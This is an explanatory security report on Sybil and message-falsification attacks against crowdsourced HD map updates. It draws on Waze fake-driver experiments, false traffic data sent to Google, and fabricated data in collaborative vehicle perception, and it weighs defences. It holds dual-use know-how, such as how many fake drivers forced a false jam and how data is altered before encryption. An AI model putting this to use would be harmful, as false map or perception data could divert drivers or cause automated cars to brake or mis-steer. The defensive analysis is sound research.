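# Sybil and message falsification attacks on crowdsourced HD map updates for autonomous vehicles

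## How vehicles keep HD maps current, and where false data can enter

A high-definition (HD) map is a digital map, accurate to centimetres or decimetres, that an automated vehicle uses to locate itself and plan its path. Unlike a phone's navigation map, which shows roads, it shows each lane's borders and centreline, the signs that apply to the lane and the lanes it leads into.

HD maps must be updated as roads change. Map companies began with survey vehicles that carry laser scanners and high-grade positioning equipment, but these cost too much to send down every street often. Many companies now also collect reports from ordinary customers' cars. A crowdsourced map update is a change that a company makes to the shared map based on many such reports.

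The mapping company doesn't control the cars and usually can't check the road itself, so an attacker who invents many fake vehicles (a Sybil attack), or who sends or alters false reports (message falsification), might get a false entry into a map that thousands of other vehicles then load. It is unclear how well this would work against a real HD map, because most of the evidence comes from simulations and from related systems such as phone navigation apps.

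### What the map holds

No industry standard defines the contents of an HD map. *High-Definition Maps* (Elghazaly, Frank et al., 2023), a survey, sorts them into six layers. *WIP* (Sato, Kobayashi et al., 2025), a work-in-progress paper on map tampering, gives each of those layers an update interval.

| Layer | What it holds | Update interval |
|---|---|---|
| Base map | A dense 3D model of the road and its surroundings, usually a cloud of laser-measured points | Weeks to months |
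| Geometric | Shapes and positions: lane borders, centrelines, kerbs, crossings, signs | Days to weeks |
| Semantic | Meanings: speed limits, direction of travel, turn lanes, types of sign | Days to weeks |
| Road connectivity | Which lane leads into which, including through junctions | Days to weeks |
| Priors | Patterns learned from past drives: usual traffic flow, accident zones, parking | Every few hours |
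| Real-time | Congestion, closures, weather, traffic signals, other vehicles | Real time |

The geometric layer of an HD map stores a stop sign only as a point with coordinates, and the semantic layer labels that point as a stop sign. An error in either layer can mislead a vehicle even when the other layer is correct.

The intervals are rough. Sato and colleagues based them on *Operational Behavior of a High Definition Map Application* (2020), a white paper from the Automotive Edge Computing Consortium, an industry group. That paper defines four layers solely by how fast the data changes: seconds for vehicles and pedestrians, minutes for fallen objects and illegally parked cars, hours for road works and lane closures, and a day or longer for lanes and traffic signals. Sato and colleagues themselves spread the intervals over six layers, and the result fits some data badly. The NDS Association,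 which develops the map-data structure NDS.Live, points out that speed limits and warning signs can change many times a day, yet both are in a layer with an interval of days to weeks.

Still, the ordering is useful, because the interval affects how long a false entry survives. As Sato and colleagues argue, a falsehood in the base map can sit there for a long time, while one in the real-time layer spreads at once. (Presumably it also goes away sooner, when fresh reports replace it.)

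Companies and governments have not agreed on whether an HD map includes the fast-changing layers. According to AECC in 2020, HERE, Volvo and one of Toyota's research companies counted only the two slowest-changing of the four layers, while TomTom, Waymo and the Japanese and European governments expected all four. A false traffic jam is therefore an attack on the HD map only under the broader definition. Under the narrower one, it is an attack on a separate traffic service.

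### How a vehicle uses it

Localisation is a vehicle's estimate of its own position and heading. Elghazaly and colleagues put the accuracy that an automated vehicle needs at 10 centimetres, which ordinary satellite positioning cannot provide. The vehicle improves its estimate by matching sensor data against the map. It can match individual features, such as lane markings and signs, or it can search for the position at which its whole laser scan best fits the base map's point cloud. The second method tends to give the better estimate but needs far more storage and computing. A localisation error affects every later step, since the vehicle places every object and planned movement relative to its estimated position.

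Sato and colleagues describe three levels of planning that use the map. Mission planning picks the route through the network of lanes. Behaviour planning applies the rules of the road to decisions such as changing lane or crossing a junction. Motion planning works out the exact path and adjusts it for obstacles and comfort. The map also helps the vehicle predict what other vehicles will do, because most drivers follow the lanes.

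Engineers sometimes call the HD map a virtual sensor. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) notes that it covers more than 200 metres and reaches around corners. It also works in snow. But the map is most valuable where the vehicle's other sensors can't reach, and the vehicle can't check the map against them there.

### Who crowdsources maps now

*Maps for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of industry practice with contributors from Huawei and the carmaker Chery, describes a first period, from 2015 to 2021, when survey vehicles built expensive HD maps that mostly covered highways. From about 2021, companies moved to what the paper calls Lite maps, which production cars with consumer-grade sensors help to build. Its examples are Mobileye's REM, Huawei's RoadCode, NavInfo's HD Lite, Tencent's HD Air and Baidu's MapAuto.

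A Lite map is simpler and less accurate than a surveyed map, but it still has lane-level detail and the vehicle uses it for planning, so it counts as an HD map for the purpose of these attacks. It is more exposed to them than a surveyed map because its data comes from the public's cars. In September 2025, Chen and colleagues called Lite maps the mainstream of the industry and said that city streets require daily updates for safe automated driving. Some companies, including Uber and Huawei according to the survey, pay drivers to detour and collect data on new or remote roads with little traffic.

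Companies vary a lot in how much they depend on the map. Waymo makes a detailed map of an area before its vehicles operate there, whereas Tesla's cars work mainly from live perception and use basic map data for some navigation functions, according to Sato and colleagues. The distinction is not sharp, since Chen and colleagues credit Tesla's automatic labelling of road data with starting the Lite map trend. A newer approach replaces the explicit map with knowledge of roads stored in a neural network's weights. Chen and colleagues thought this was a real trend but found that most such systems were not yet in wide commercial use.

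Carmakers are still buying cloud-supported driver assistance. In July 2026, Mobileye announced that it would supply its Cloud-Enhanced Driver Assist for some future Stellantis vehicles (Larkin, 2026, *Mobileye to Supply Cloud-Enhanced ADAS for Select Future Stellantis Vehicles*). The edge-computing consortium AECC chose the HD map update as the worked example in the implementation guide of its Industry Blueprint 1.0, introduced in *From Architecture to Implementation*.

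It is hard for a map company to accept reports only from a few trusted vehicles. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Dual-Role AoI-based Incentive Mechanism for HD map Crowdsourcing*, observe that the vehicles that contribute data are also the map's customers. They add that some information, such as fog or a construction area, needs updating within seconds or minutes. A company that wants updates that fast across a country needs a great many contributors, and it will know very little about most of them.

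### One repainted lane, from road to map

Suppose a city repaints a lane approaching a junction, and traffic that used to go straight on must now turn left. This changes a road marking (geometric layer), the lane's type (semantic) and the lanes it leads into (connectivity).

As a customer's car drives, its software turns camera images, and laser scans if it has them, into vector elements (labelled lines and polygons). The methods that Chen and colleagues review cover about 60 by 30 metres using data from a single moment, or 100 by 50 metres when they also use earlier frames.

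False data can enter even here, before any message exists. Sato and colleagues suggest that somebody could put up a fake sign or paint false markings, which passing cars would then report as real. Researchers have shown that such tricks fool a vehicle's perception. Sato and colleagues infer that the false features would also end up in a published map, but they did not test this.

**Change detection** compares a car's latest sensor data with the existing map. Older systems did this on the company's server after the car uploaded its data. In newer systems, the car makes the comparison on board, using the map it downloaded earlier, and sends data only if it finds a difference.

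On-board detection works rather badly. Chen and colleagues report from their own industry experience that most companies' detectors have a high false-alarm rate, because something temporarily blocks the road, the software misreads a marking, or a truck hides it. Wijaya and colleagues explain that a single pass is often not enough, because a car that drives by once cannot tell whether a marking is gone or covered by a parked van. Pooling several drives helps, and one laser-based method that did so improved the F1 score, which balances missed changes against false alarms, by 14.46% over single-drive detection. These errors are a security problem because a deliberately false report would arrive among many honest mistakes.

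**Upload.** The car sends its finding over the mobile network or by V2X (vehicle-to-everything communication, in which vehicles, roadside equipment and servers exchange messages), depending on the map layer. Elghazaly and colleagues note that a 2G or 3G connection is enough for map layers that change slowly, while the state of a traffic signal or the presence of a pedestrian requires specialised radio links. The repainted lane in our example is less urgent, so the car can report it over the mobile network.

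What a car sends matters more than how it sends it. In the Lite map systems that Chen and colleagues describe, the car discards the raw images to protect privacy and uploads only the vector elements, sometimes with a low-resolution picture for a human to check. Sending only results also clearly reduces data volume. In a rough estimate that assumed a car meets road works 2.3 times a day, AECC calculated that it would upload 14.2 megabytes daily if it sent only results and 49.4 megabytes if it sent sensor data. For five million cars, that is about 71 terabytes a day compared with 247.

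Privacy and cost both favour sending a vehicle's conclusions without the sensor data behind them, but this weakens security. A server that receives only "this lane now turns left" has little to re-examine. A software program with no car or camera could in principle submit the same few lines of data. An attacker between the car and the server could also try to alter a genuine report in transit.

**Map fusion.** The server combines several vehicles' observations into one map entry. It typically aligns the local maps with each other, discards outliers and merges the rest into a single line or sign. Wijaya and colleagues describe a collaborative method that cut the average error in the position of traffic signs from 8 metres to 1.5, and a successor that reduced the error to between 8 and 20 centimetres after a thousand vehicles passed.

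Averaging works so well because honest errors are largely independent, so one car placing a sign too far left is offset by another placing it too far right. A thousand false reports from one attacker are not independent, so their errors need not cancel. The usual quality weights don't help much either. CleanMAP, one of the systems in Chen and colleagues' survey, scores each contribution from 0 to 10 on things such as blur, lighting and obstruction. This can help find a dirty camera, but an invented observation can be perfectly sharp. Sato and colleagues single out map fusion as a place where an attacker could inject false data.

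A map change has to be confirmed before it becomes official. AECC assumes that confirmation means detection by "not one but dozens" of vehicles. Elghazaly and colleagues wrote in 2023 that many commercial maps also go through manual checks, and they considered getting reliable map data from crowdsourcing an unsolved problem.

Requiring matching reports from dozens of vehicles before changing the map works well against errors and would stop a single vehicle from falsifying it. The rule's protection against a Sybil attack depends on how hard it is for one attacker to pose as dozens of vehicles, and there is none if anyone can freely create new identities.

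**Publication and download.** The company replaces either a whole section of the map or only the affected road, then repairs the connections to the neighbouring parts. Vehicles fetch the new version and load the portion along their route. False data can also enter at this stage, without any vehicle reports. Sato and colleagues list compromised suppliers, distribution servers and authorised update nodes as possible sources, as well as open maps such as OpenStreetMap that anyone may edit. They also stress that a wrong map entry reaches every car that loads it, whereas a sensor attack such as blinding a camera affects one car.

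The last check is the receiving car's own perception. Chen and colleagues write that today's systems prompt the driver to take over when they detect a mismatch between the road and the map. This is a reasonable fallback for a car that has a driver, but it only works if the sensors detect the mismatch in time.

### Sybil attacks, falsified messages and who can carry them out

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many participants to gain influence that the system grants per identity. The rule of dozens grants influence this way, as does any fusion method that gives each vehicle a vote. Message falsification means sending false content, or altering a genuine message in transit, so that receivers accept it as true.

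Sybil attacks and message falsification often occur together, since invented vehicles have to report something, and their reports are normally false. But the two call for different remedies. To counter a Sybil attack, the system must establish how many real vehicles sent the reports, whereas countering falsification requires checking that the content is true, or at least unaltered since it was sent. A single real car using its own identity can also falsify messages, though its data is unlikely to outweigh reports from nearby vehicles.

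It also matters whether the attacker is an outsider or an insider. An outsider has no valid credentials and has to break in, intercept traffic or impersonate someone. An insider holds credentials that the system accepts, such as a car owner who has tampered with the car's software or a criminal who has taken over somebody else's vehicle. Encryption and digital signatures protect well against outsiders but much less against insiders. A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not that its contents are true. The distinction nearly disappears where a service lets anyone register in a minute, because any outsider can then become an insider, perhaps with many accounts.

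### The threat as published, and its source

*Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of attacks and defences, applies Sybil and message falsification attacks to HD maps. In the survey's version of the Sybil attack, the attacker creates many "fake drivers" with false GPS positions at a chosen location. The system then detects a false traffic jam, which interferes with localisation and navigation in real vehicles. In its version of message falsification, the attacker intercepts and alters traffic information between a vehicle and the HD map server, so that other vehicles get misleading updates from the server.

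Deng and colleagues cite a single work for both attacks, the 2014 paper *Exploiting Social Navigation* by Ben Sinai and colleagues. The paper is about Waze, a phone app that gives directions to human drivers, and did not involve HD maps or automated vehicles.

The work by Deng and colleagues bears on the first step of the claim, that fake drivers can produce a fake jam. It also bears on the navigation half of the second step, since a car that receives a false report of a jam will probably drive around it. It does not support the part about localisation. A jam belongs in the map's real-time layer, while a vehicle locates itself against lane markings, signs and point clouds, which are in layers that update more slowly. Deng and colleagues describe no mechanism by which a false traffic report would shift a car's estimate of its own position, and it is hard to think of one.

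Waze is a partial analogy for a crowdsourced HD map because both use a server that accepts a claim about the road when enough participants report it, which is what a Sybil attack exploits. But faking a traffic jam requires only positions and speeds, while faking a repainted lane requires lane geometry that fits the surrounding map and agrees across dozens of supposed vehicles, while contradicting what honest cars at the same junction are sending. How much harder this is in practice is an empirical question that a study of Waze can't answer.

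Deng and colleagues say they will not treat attacks on cloud services in detail, because these belong more to conventional cybersecurity, and they devote most of their survey to attacks on sensors and neural networks. Their one paragraph on protecting map updates covers encryption and authentication of GPS data in transit, a secret key shared between the supplier and the vehicle, and a chain of hashes (digital fingerprints) over the pieces of an update package. The last two come from research on delivering software to cars, so they protect the path from the company to the vehicle. None of the three would stop a fake driver from sending invented positions to the server over a properly encrypted connection.

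## Fake drivers on the Waze traffic map

Two groups of researchers have put simulated drivers on the live map of the navigation app Waze and changed what it displayed. The first group, at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, published its results in 2014. The second, mainly at the University of California, Santa Barbara, ran larger tests on empty roads in North America.

Waze had about 50 million users when Google bought it in June 2013. It collects two kinds of traffic data. Alerts are reports that drivers enter by hand, such as an accident or a police car. Jams come from the positions and speeds that phones send automatically, as the National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025) explains. When the Technion group ran its tests, only the automatic data influenced Waze's recommended routes. A traffic jam reported by hand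 appeared as a notice on the map but didn't change anyone's route.

### Fifteen drivers on a campus

In *Exploiting Social Navigation*, Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues (2014) ran the genuine Waze app on simulated phones and fed those phones false positions. Waze's server treated each phone as a car on a campus road. Because the app was genuine, Waze could not have stopped the attack by hardening the protocol between app and server. That defense might have worked against Jeske's 2013 attack.

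The main difficulty was finding out what Waze counted as a jam, because the company had never published its method. Many attempts failed, but 15 simulated drivers were eventually enough to make Waze draw the road in red, with an average speed of 8 km/h. The jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after they stopped.

It also changed Waze's recommended route from one that was 1.5 km long and took 3 minutes to one that was 1.6 km long and took 4. The extra delay of about a minute is modest compared with the abstract's claim to "dramatically influence routing decisions". The experiment shows that fake drivers could change a recommendation, but it doesn't measure how far they could divert someone in a city, where a detour might add much more time.

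The press made the attack sound bigger than the paper does. Gravé-Lazi wrote in *Technion students find way to hack Waze, create fake traffic jams* that the jam lasted "for hours on end" and caused motorists to leave their planned routes, neither of which the paper reports.

False alerts were easier to produce than false jams. Any user could post an alert, and it stayed on the map for roughly 20 minutes, or longer if other users confirmed it. Ben Sinai and colleagues pointed out that fake drivers could supply the confirmations, and could also vote genuine alerts off the map. They did not test false road closures or false corrections to the map's layout, the closest Waze equivalents to a false HD map update, because they thought the risk to real drivers was too great.

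### A thousand drivers on a Texas highway

*Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang et al., 2015) describes a way to simulate a driver with much less computing power. A single server could run 1,000 simulated drivers at once, using about 2% of its processor.

On an empty road, one slow simulated car was enough to make Waze display a traffic jam. The team tested this on a highway, a local road and a residential street in rural Texas, then on 18 more roads in five other US states and British Columbia, and it worked every time. This is unsurprising, since Waze had no data from other cars to outweigh the fake report.

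The team tested how Waze handled conflicting speeds by sending slow and fast simulated cars past the same spot together and varying the mix. The speed Waze displayed was closer to the larger group's speed than a plain average would have been. In another test, three slow cars kept a jam on the map for 50 minutes while two fast cars, representing honest drivers, kept passing through.

In the largest test, the researchers put 1,000 simulated cars on a secluded Texas highway in the middle of the night. The jam appeared on Waze after five minutes and remained for the whole hour of the test. One car would have been enough to create a jam on that road, so using 1,000 adds little to the evidence about jams. However, the test shows that Waze accepted 1,000 vehicles from one computer, at one internet address, for an hour.

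Neither team showed that fake drivers can outvote real traffic on a busy road. In the Santa Barbara tests, the "honest" drivers were simulated too. The Technion campus had real Waze users, but the paper doesn't report how many drove along the road during the fake jam. Real traffic would make the attack harder. Wang and colleagues found that a false jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes if no other cars came by, but Waze removed it within 2 to 5 minutes once the overall speed returned to normal.

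Google Maps takes some information from Waze. Wang and colleagues found that false alerts about accidents, construction sites and objects on the road appeared on Google Maps about two minutes after they appeared on Waze, but false congestion didn't carry over. They don't explain why, but Google Maps also collects phone positions itself, so it probably didn't need Waze's speed estimates. It seems to have relied on Waze to check the alerts.

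Neither team altered an HD map or misled an automated vehicle, and neither needed a V2X credential, because Waze didn't require one. Most of the false entries would have disappeared on their own within half an hour.

### Why the vote failed

A crowd vote about traffic works only if the number of votes reflects the number of cars. Waze had nothing to ensure this. Creating an account took almost no effort, and the server accepted whatever position the phone reported.

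The connection between phone and server was already encrypted. This protects a driver's data from a stranger on the network, but it didn't stop the attack because the attacker owned the phone. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker who controls both the device and the app on it can work out how the app communicates with the server and imitate it.

Waze gave extra weight to the majority of drivers, which made matters worse because it discounted real drivers once fake ones outnumbered them. The rule is sensible when drivers are honest, since it presumably keeps one parked car or lost tourist from making a clear road appear congested.

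Winning such a vote costs roughly the number of honest voters multiplied by the price of one more identity. Waze had an enormous number of honest users in total, but this didn't protect quiet roads, where few of them were driving, and it gave little protection anywhere if identities were nearly free.

Reputation could in principle make an attack harder, because the attacker would have to spend time building up each account. Waze told its users that their reports would gain influence as they reached higher levels. But users advanced by driving and reporting, and the Technion team's simulated drivers earned points for both. Waze couldn't tell that the driving was simulated. The team had also made its drivers behave like humans, but when it later removed this behavior, Waze still reported the jam.

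An HD map company that accepts data only from known cars is better protected against fake vehicles than Waze was. A carmaker can install a credential in each car at the factory, so an attacker can't add a thousand fake cars by filling in forms. The owner of a real car could still send false data from it.

### Testing on a live service

Both teams experimented on a live service with real users, and they handled this differently. The Technion researchers avoided major roads and chose the campus because it was small and fairly closed off. They also wanted real Waze users nearby to make the results credible, so some may have seen the false jam.

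The project angered some people. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues, 2015), a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, included a slide with one angry response. The critic wrote that the students and their adviser had "lost their moral compass" and compared the project to physically blocking a major road. That seems exaggerated for a one-minute detour on a campus, but it is fair to object that the drivers had not agreed to take part.

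The Santa Barbara team was more careful. The university's ethics board reviewed the plan and found the study exempt from further oversight. The researchers worked on rural roads between about 2 and 5 a.m. and continuously scanned the area for other Waze users. They stopped two tests when real users came near. According to Splinter's *If you use Waze, hackers can stalk you*, which made the work famous, those drivers were still up to 10 miles away. The team couldn't detect users who had set the app to invisible, but thought there were few of them.

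These precautions are the main reason the evidence is limited. A convincing test of whether fake drivers can outvote real ones has to include real drivers, and researchers probably could not run it on a public road without misleading them. A company could run the test privately on a copy of its own system.

### What Waze changed

The Technion group told Waze about the attack two months before publishing. In the 2015 talk, Ben Sinai and colleagues said that Waze changed its registration process about six months after publication. After another six months, the attack no longer seemed to work, at least on the small scale they had tried. They also said that Waze had begun to use information from phone carriers, as they had recommended, but they weren't entirely sure and put two question marks after the claim on their summary slide.

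The Santa Barbara team's experience suggests that any such fix was narrow. Ben Zhao, the professor who led the team, told Splinter in April 2016 that his group had been running experiments since spring 2014 and that Waze had never blocked them, even though thousands of apparent users connected from a few internet addresses.

Zhao's team had trouble reaching the right people. *Ghost Riders*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, is a longer version of the study that a journal accepted in March 2018. It describes how the team tried contacts in Google's security and Android teams before writing up the work in November 2014. Those attempts failed, but the team eventually got a message through with the help of another contact, Niels Provos.

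By then they had a second finding, which worried them more than the jams. Waze showed its users other drivers nearby, so a large group of simulated drivers could follow a real person around. Most of Waze's changes were a response to this tracking attack:

- By October 2015, the app had stopped sending a user's position unless the user was actually driving, and it hid the start and end of each trip. (The conference paper dates this update to April 2016.)
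- In April 2016, the day after the Splinter story appeared, Waze responded publicly. It switched off the social features in old versions of the app and disguised the messages between the newest version and the server. The researchers decoded the messages within a day, and their simulated drivers worked again.
- In May 2016, Waze began working with the team. It started to require verification by text message before showing a user any identifying information about other drivers, and it removed the usernames and account-creation times that had made people easy to follow.

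Waze went further in its April statement, saying it had put safeguards in place to "prevent ghost riders from affecting system behavior", as quoted in Splinter's *Waze comes up with a fix for hack that let researchers track users' movements*. According to NoCamels, an Israeli technology news site, Waze also disputed that hackers could create fake traffic jams and stressed that nobody had compromised user accounts or breached a server. The claim about accounts and servers was probably true, but a Sybil attack doesn't require compromising either, because the attacker uses their own accounts and sends data that the server accepts.

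The changes in 2015 and 2016 made Waze's users considerably harder to track but did much less for the accuracy of the traffic map, because none of the changes checked whether a reported position was true. Wang and colleagues tested the new text-message check and got a simulated driver past it. They don't report another attempt to create fake congestion, so it is unclear from their work how well the attack would have worked after May 2016.

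Google has since documented how Waze rates its alerts in *Get traffic data with the Waze Data Feed*, an undated help page for organisations that receive Waze's data. Each alert has a reliability score from 0 to 10, which starts at 5 and depends on other drivers' reactions and the reporter's level, from 1 to 6. A separate confidence score uses only the reactions of drivers on the road. These scores should help a road agency decide whether to believe a report of a crash, but they are based on reactions and levels, both of which simulated drivers could collect in 2014. The scores also don't show whether the phones that produced a jam on the map were really on the road. Waze may well check this in ways it has good reasons not to disclose, but outsiders can't judge those checks.

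### Would the proposed remedies work?

Ben Sinai and colleagues thought the best defence was to use data from the mobile phone carrier. Waze would first tie each account to a verified phone number and give unverified users much less weight. It would then check, at random times, whether a phone's reported position was consistent with the cellular antenna serving it. An attacker could still create a fake jam, but would need equipment near the target road and a SIM card for each fake driver. The researchers considered this defence secure and fairly simple, with the carrier's fees as the main drawback.

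Wang and colleagues argued that disposable numbers can defeat a phone-number check, which their own test later confirmed, and that checking positions through cell towers would require impractically large changes to the towers. The first objection is weaker than it looks. Getting one simulated driver past a text message doesn't show that an attacker could afford to do it a thousand times, and a defence against Sybil attacks achieves much of its purpose if it makes each identity cost money. The objection about towers is more serious, because Waze can't make the change by itself. Because one antenna can serve a whole neighbourhood, a tower check would also miss a device close to its claimed position, though it would expose one in another country.

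The alternative was behavioural analysis, which looks for accounts that don't act like human drivers. Its big advantage is that the company can do it alone. Even a crude version would have caught both experiments, since each sent its traffic from one or a few internet addresses. But both teams expected a determined attacker to adapt by connecting through the mobile network or imitating real drivers more closely. The company would have to keep improving its detector, and every false alarm would penalise a real customer.

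Wang and colleagues considered several other checks and found a problem with each. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out software, would annoy and distract drivers, and attackers can pay people to solve them. Recognising individual phones by tiny flaws in their motion sensors becomes unreliable with around 100,000 phones. An attacker can get around a limit on each account's reports by using more accounts. A rule that discards contradictory reports would let an attacker block reports on any road by contradicting the honest drivers there. If an HD map company froze a map entry whenever reports conflicted, an attacker could similarly keep the old entry in place after the road had changed.

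"Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services" proposes having phones that pass each other on the road confirm each other's presence. The paper reports trials of this check in real cars, both parked and on a highway, but it tests only in simulation how well the check would expose fake drivers.

Even perfect verification of phones would not prevent every fake traffic jam, as the artist Simon Weckert demonstrated in Berlin. On 1 February 2020, according to Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020), Weckert pulled 99 second-hand smartphones through the streets in a handcart and created traffic jams on Google Maps. The phones and their positions were real, and by Weckert's account each phone had its own SIM card, so a carrier check would presumably have approved all 99. Google wrongly assumed that each phone was in a separate car. The trick worked only when the street was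 otherwise empty, Android Authority (2020) reported, which was also a weakness of the simulated jams.

Crowdsourced data should be harder to fake when it comes from vehicles than when it comes from phones, because one person can pull 99 phones in a handcart but cannot move that many cars at once. This advantage depends on the server being able to tell a car from a phone or a program.

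## False reports from real senders: traffic services and shared vehicle perception

Even if a server could confirm that every report came from a real car, some reports could still be false. Someone can change a report's content at the sender, in transit or at the server, and encryption protects it only in transit.

### Sender, transit and server

When a car reports a repainted lane to a map company, anyone who controls the car's software can change the report before the car encrypts it. Encryption then protects the false version on its way to the server. The server also gets a false report if the car's sensors are faulty, or if an attacker blinds them or feeds them false signals from outside.

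An attacker who tries to alter a report in transit is somewhere on the network between the car and the server. TLS, the protocol that secures most internet connections, encrypts the message so outsiders can't read it and includes a check that fails if anyone alters it. The attacker can still block the report. Deng and colleagues mean this version when they describe message falsification against HD maps, and it is probably the easiest of the three for a map company to prevent.

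The company has to decrypt the reports on its server before it can combine them. An intruder or a dishonest employee could then change a report or the map itself. Ordinary computer security, such as access controls and logs, protects against this.

The main experiments below all falsified data at the sender.

### A false jam on Google's map

Google added live traffic to Google Maps in 2007, and from 2011 its navigation used this data to route drivers around jams. By 2013, the service was drawing on positions sent by Android phones. In March 2013, Tobias Jeske of Hamburg's technical university showed at the Black Hat Europe security conference that the service would accept false positions. *Floating Car Data from Smartphones* (Jeske, 2013) presents two images of Google's map at a motorway ramp in Hamburg, one from before the attack and one with the false traffic data, when the road was actually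 clear.

The phone's TLS connection to Google remained intact. Jeske explained the failure by asking, "what if the attacker controls the beginning of the TLS tunnel?" The tunnel begins in the phone, so the phone's owner can be the attacker.

Waze was less well protected because at that time it encrypted only the login and sent positions unencrypted, so its reports were exposed in transit as well as at the sender. Jeske said that the attack would also work on Waze, although linking positions to user accounts made it harder. But Waze accepted positions even from phones that hadn't logged in. He based his conclusion about Waze on the messages between app and server, whereas for Google he had the map images.

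The trade publication GoAuto (2013) quoted Jeske's warning that an attacker with little money could manipulate traffic data worldwide, sending people into jams or keeping roads clear. The claim of worldwide reach makes sense because his false data travelled over the internet. In 2007, Andrea Barisani and Daniele Bianco had shown how to send counterfeit messages to navigation devices that received traffic news over FM radio, but their transmitter had to be within range of the device. But Jeske's images cover only one ramp. They show that Google accepted the data, not that any driver changed route or that the attack would work on a road with many phones reporting accurate data.

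### Why Google couldn't tell who was reporting

The obvious remedy is to make every phone prove its identity with each report, but the company would then have a record of everywhere the phone's owner goes. Jeske noted that users want privacy while the provider wants correct data.

In 2013, Google's system did badly on both privacy and authentication. Each Android phone had an identifier that Google generated when the phone first started and that never changed, even after a restart. Phones also sent their location when Google Maps wasn't in use, unless the owner turned this off. So Google could follow an honest phone over time, but the identifier didn't prove that a report came from a real phone at a real place, and an attacker could stay anonymous.

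Jeske proposed a remedy based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It works like a book of anonymous tickets:

1. The phone identifies itself to the company once and receives a "ticket dispenser". This is a secret value that the company signs without seeing it.
2. For each report, the phone uses the dispenser to make a new ticket. It attaches the ticket to its position and proves that the ticket came from a dispenser the company had signed.
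3. The company checks the proof and looks the ticket up in a list of used ones. If the ticket is new, the company accepts the report and adds the ticket to the list.

The company learns that some registered phone sent the report, but not which one, and it can't use the tickets to link two reports from the same phone. Each ticket is valid for a fixed period, such as 15 minutes. A phone can make only a limited number of tickets per period, so it can't send enough reports to look like a queue of cars.

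The scheme was fast enough to use. A Nexus S, a phone from 2010, took 318 milliseconds to prepare a report and could do most of that work in advance. A server took 7 milliseconds to check the report. These timings are for security equivalent to about 1024-bit RSA, which is too weak today, so a current version would need longer keys, but phones are also much faster now.

Tickets limit how many reports a phone can send but don't ensure that the reports are true. A registered phone can still attach a valid ticket to a false position, and an attacker who can register a thousand phones gets a thousand phones' worth of tickets. Simon Weckert's 99 phones in a handcart would all have qualified for tickets. Jeske claimed only that the scheme makes manipulation more difficult. He also suggested adding a way to identify users who misbehave, and requiring regular re-registration, perhaps weekly, so that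 the company can remove bad devices.

Both extensions assume that the company can recognise a false report. To do this, the company has to compare the report with other evidence about the road, because even good credentials don't show that a sender's report is true. V2X pseudonym certificates, which try to reconcile privacy with authentication in a similar way, have the same limitation. Phones provide little evidence about the road, but cars have cameras and laser scanners.

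### Cars that share what they see

In shared perception, which researchers usually call collaborative or cooperative perception, nearby vehicles send each other sensor data by radio. A car waiting to turn can then detect a cyclist hidden behind a truck, using data from a car on the other side of the truck. The vehicles exchange data about ten times a second, and each builds a live picture of the road around it.

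*V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2021) examines the European design for these messages. A message lists the objects the sender has detected and can also list areas the sender has found to be empty. The receiving car combines this with its own sensor data and stores the result in a "local dynamic map", which is the counterpart of an HD map's real-time layer and holds vehicles and pedestrians rather than lanes and signs.

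Senders sign every message, so an outsider can do little except listen. The danger is an insider who sends what Ansari and colleagues call "authenticated-but-wrong data". They identified 16 attacks and rated two as high risk, six as medium and eight as low. Almost all were easy to repeat because they needed no special hardware. The ratings are fairly low mainly because each false message carries the attacker's certificate and honest vehicles nearby could contradict the message.

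But this depends on several vehicles reporting the same object. When the radio channel is busy, vehicles following the European design leave out objects that others have already reported. This saves capacity but removes the evidence needed to expose a false report. Ansari and colleagues also found that the European standards of 2021 specified misbehaviour checks for vehicles' reports about themselves but not yet for shared perception.

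### How often one dishonest car succeeds

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, USENIX Security Symposium, 2024), a study led by the University of Michigan, measured what a single insider could do. It assumed that the attacker fully controls one participating car, including its sensors and software, but can't break the encryption or take over the other cars, at least some of which are honest. The attacker tries to make another car, the victim, detect a vehicle that isn't there or miss one that is.

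This attacker doesn't need to defeat the V2X security standards, because the car alters its data before creating the protected message. Jeske found the same weakness in Google's TLS connection with phones.

The researchers ran 300 simulated scenes for each type of attack, with three to five connected cars in each scene and the false or missing vehicle within 30 metres of the victim. They tested three kinds of data that cars can share: raw laser scans, the intermediate features that a neural network extracts from the scans, and lists of detected objects. The last two columns of the table give the results of the team's own defence.

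| What the cars share | Attack | Attack succeeded | Defence detected it | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw laser scans | Add a vehicle | 86.0% | 83.8% | 2.0% |
| Raw laser scans | Remove a vehicle | 87.3% | 81.2% | 5.6% |
| Neural-network features | Add a vehicle | 90.0% | 83.4% | 2.0% |
| Neural-network features | Remove a vehicle | 99.3% | 83.6% | 2.2% |
| List of objects | Add a vehicle | 98.7% | 80.8% | 2.7% |
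| List of objects | Remove a vehicle | 0.3% | Not reported | Not reported |

The success rates are high, but an added vehicle counted as a success if the victim detected anything that even slightly overlapped the intended spot. Some of these phantom vehicles were probably badly placed, though they can still make a car brake.

Removing a vehicle from a list of objects almost never worked (0.3%, last row), because an honest car that could see the vehicle still listed it, and the victim accepted any object on anyone's list. The same rule made adding a fake vehicle almost trivial. Requiring several cars to agree would make fake objects harder to add, but the system would miss some real objects that only one car can see.

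The team also collected data with three Lincoln sedans at Mcity, the university's test facility for connected vehicles. They recorded eight scenarios and then ran the attacks on the recordings, using Baidu's Apollo driving software to make the victim's decisions. The sensor data and roads were real, but no car on the track braked in response to a fake object.

In one scenario, the victim was turning right on a green light. When the cars shared laser scans, a false vehicle crossing the victim's path appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped the car to give way. When they shared features, the attack put a false obstacle directly in front of the victim in 92% of frames.

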